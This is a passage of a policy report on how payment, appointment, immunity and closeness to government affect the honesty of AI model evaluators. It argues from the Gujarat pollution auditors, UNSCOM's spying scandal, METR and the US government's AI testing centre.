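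The researchers included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and changed the rules for a random half of them. They set the assigned auditors' fee high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Auditors knew there was a 20 per cent chance of an unannounced visit to repeat their readings, and in the second year their pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell from 29 per cent of readings to about 6 per cent. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

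Some auditors in the experiment worked both for plants under the new rules and for plants outside them. They could lose their certification for a false report on either, yet they reported more honestly on the plants under the new rules. The written law was the same in both cases, so something else must have changed their behaviour.

The experiment doesn't prove that pay and appointment matter more than liability, because it never varied liability. The changes it tested may have worked partly through the threat of punishment. A decently paid auditor has more to lose if the regulator decertifies it, and repeat measurements make the regulator more likely to catch false reports. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. They also showed that a government can get much more honest audits without changing the law on who can sue, and that a severe penalty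 achieves little if nobody checks the auditors' work.

### Evaluators who depend on goodwill

METR takes no money from developers for its evaluations, which removes one of the incentives that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but another remains. At a California Senate hearing in October 2026, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, said that auditors were under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that the developers would keep working with them, according to CalMatters. State legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has heard much the same from other evaluators.

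Saurous's testimony is more believable because casting doubt on METR's independence was against METR's interest. But the testimony doesn't show that the pressure has changed any finding. In Gujarat, the researchers could measure the bias because they repeated the readings. Outsiders can't check METR's work at Anthropic this way because the redacted evidence stays inside the company.

Immunity from suit would do little to relieve this pressure. California's advisers have suggested that officials assign evaluators, which would address it more directly. How evaluators are paid also matters, at least for those that charge. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares them to the agencies that rated bonds before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared pool,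 an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

The bond raters also show how weak the threat of losing a licence can be. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl notes that the American government certified these agencies, as California would license AI auditors. He argues that certification made little difference because the penalties for bad ratings came many years late and were never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival, whereas a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. Scholl accepts that randomly assigning auditors could stop companies from shopping for lenient ones, though it would reduce competition between auditors.

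More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want several groups to have the same access as a developer's own safety staff. If developers agreed, one group could repeat another's tests, which would be the closest equivalent to the unannounced visits in Gujarat.

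### American spies among the weapons inspectors

Inspectors for the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which searched Iraq for forbidden weapons from 1991 to 1998, had UN immunities, but the commission still lost its reputation. National governments lent UNSCOM almost all its inspectors and headquarters staff and kept paying them, according to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a review by UNMOVIC, the body that replaced UNSCOM.

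In January 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to collect intelligence on Saddam Hussein's security services. The Clinton administration confirmed part of this, saying that UNSCOM had asked for help intercepting coded radio messages because the same services were hiding Iraq's weapons. The Americans passed on whatever helped the inspectors and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*.

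That March, Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post on a second operation, which UNSCOM had not requested. American technicians had installed radio relays for UNSCOM's surveillance cameras and had hidden antennas in the relays that picked up ordinary Iraqi army communications. The CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy head, but not Rolf Ekeus or his successor as head, Richard Butler. US officials had considered the risk that the operation would discredit arms control and decided to accept it.

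The US government would neither confirm nor deny the second operation. Ekeus doubted that it had happened, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have found the antennas. Butler reportedly told associates that he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers" if the story was true.

Iraq had already shut the inspectors out when the newspaper reports appeared, so the reports cannot have caused it to do so. It stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring at the end of October. UNSCOM's staff left in December, just before American and British air strikes. Iraq had complained for years that the inspectors were spies, and had banned American ones for a time, but spying was at most one of its reasons for shutting them out, because it also had forbidden weapons to hide and wanted economic sanctions lifted.

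The revelations made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. Russia called for it to be abolished, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). That decision reflected the allegations of spying and partiality, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, part of Britain's official inquiry report on the Iraq war. UNMOVIC did not begin inspections until November 2002, when Iraq faced a threat of invasion. UNMOVIC later found that Iraq had worked on forbidden missiles while the inspectors were away.

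The Security Council's remedy resembled the one in Gujarat. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that a panel of experts had advised the Council to use UN employees as inspectors wherever possible. UNMOVIC therefore hired and paid its own staff. The panel also advised that governments could give UNMOVIC intelligence but should expect none in return. Hans Blix, who ran UNMOVIC, told Arms Control Today in *Anticipating Inspections* that if he found people working for another agency, he would "throw them out". The inspectors kept their UN immunities.

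Iraq let the inspectors in under threat, so it is hard to say how much trust these reforms restored. UNMOVIC's review concluded that an inspectorate must be independent and "be seen to be totally independent", but warned that many lessons from Iraq may not apply elsewhere.

Although immunity didn't cause the spying, it left Iraq with no lawful way to punish a particular inspector, so Iraq could only complain to the UN or shut out the whole mission. Letting Saddam Hussein's courts try inspectors wouldn't have solved this, because the courts could have jailed honest ones too. An independent UN investigator with the power to examine complaints and publish the results might have helped both sides. American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies would need a similar investigator, because their own governments would choose and pay them, as governments did at UNSCOM.

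### CAISSI and the White House

An assessor can also lose credibility by getting too close to its own government. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the White House had asked staff at CAISSI, the American government's AI testing centre, to report informally to a White House office. Two former officials described the arrangement on condition of anonymity, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

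By then the centre looked weak. It had a budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. One director had lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress CAISSI's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a test result, but outsiders can't check unless the centre publishes its results.

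CAISI's staff have strong protection from lawsuits but have fallen silent in public, which suggests that immunity alone does not make assessors speak more freely. Their superiors control their jobs and budgets and could punish them for an unwelcome finding, and immunity from suit does not prevent that. Fixed terms for the director and a legal duty to publish results would protect them better.

### What the public has said

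Roughly three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require tests of advanced AI models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited by Jefferson Public Radio. That answer doesn't show whom they would trust to do the testing, whether they would believe the results, or whether they would care if people could sue the tester.

None of the studies of accountants, pollution auditors or weapons inspectors measured how immunity affects trust in AI assessors. Public trust is a poor guide to whether an assessor is trustworthy. Women trusted PIP's breast implants while TÜV Rheinland was certifying the company's quality system, and the prospect of lawsuits against the certifier didn't protect them from PIP's fraud.

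A survey experiment could test fairly cheaply how immunity affects public trust. Researchers could show several groups the same report that a model is safe. They could tell one group that people harmed by the model can sue the evaluator, tell another that they can't, and tell a third who chose and paid the evaluator, then ask each group how much it believes the report. In a similar experiment, they could ask developers' security staff how much internal material they would show to each kind of evaluator. The answers would still be hypothetical, and few people outside such an experiment know an evaluator's legal status until something goes wrong.
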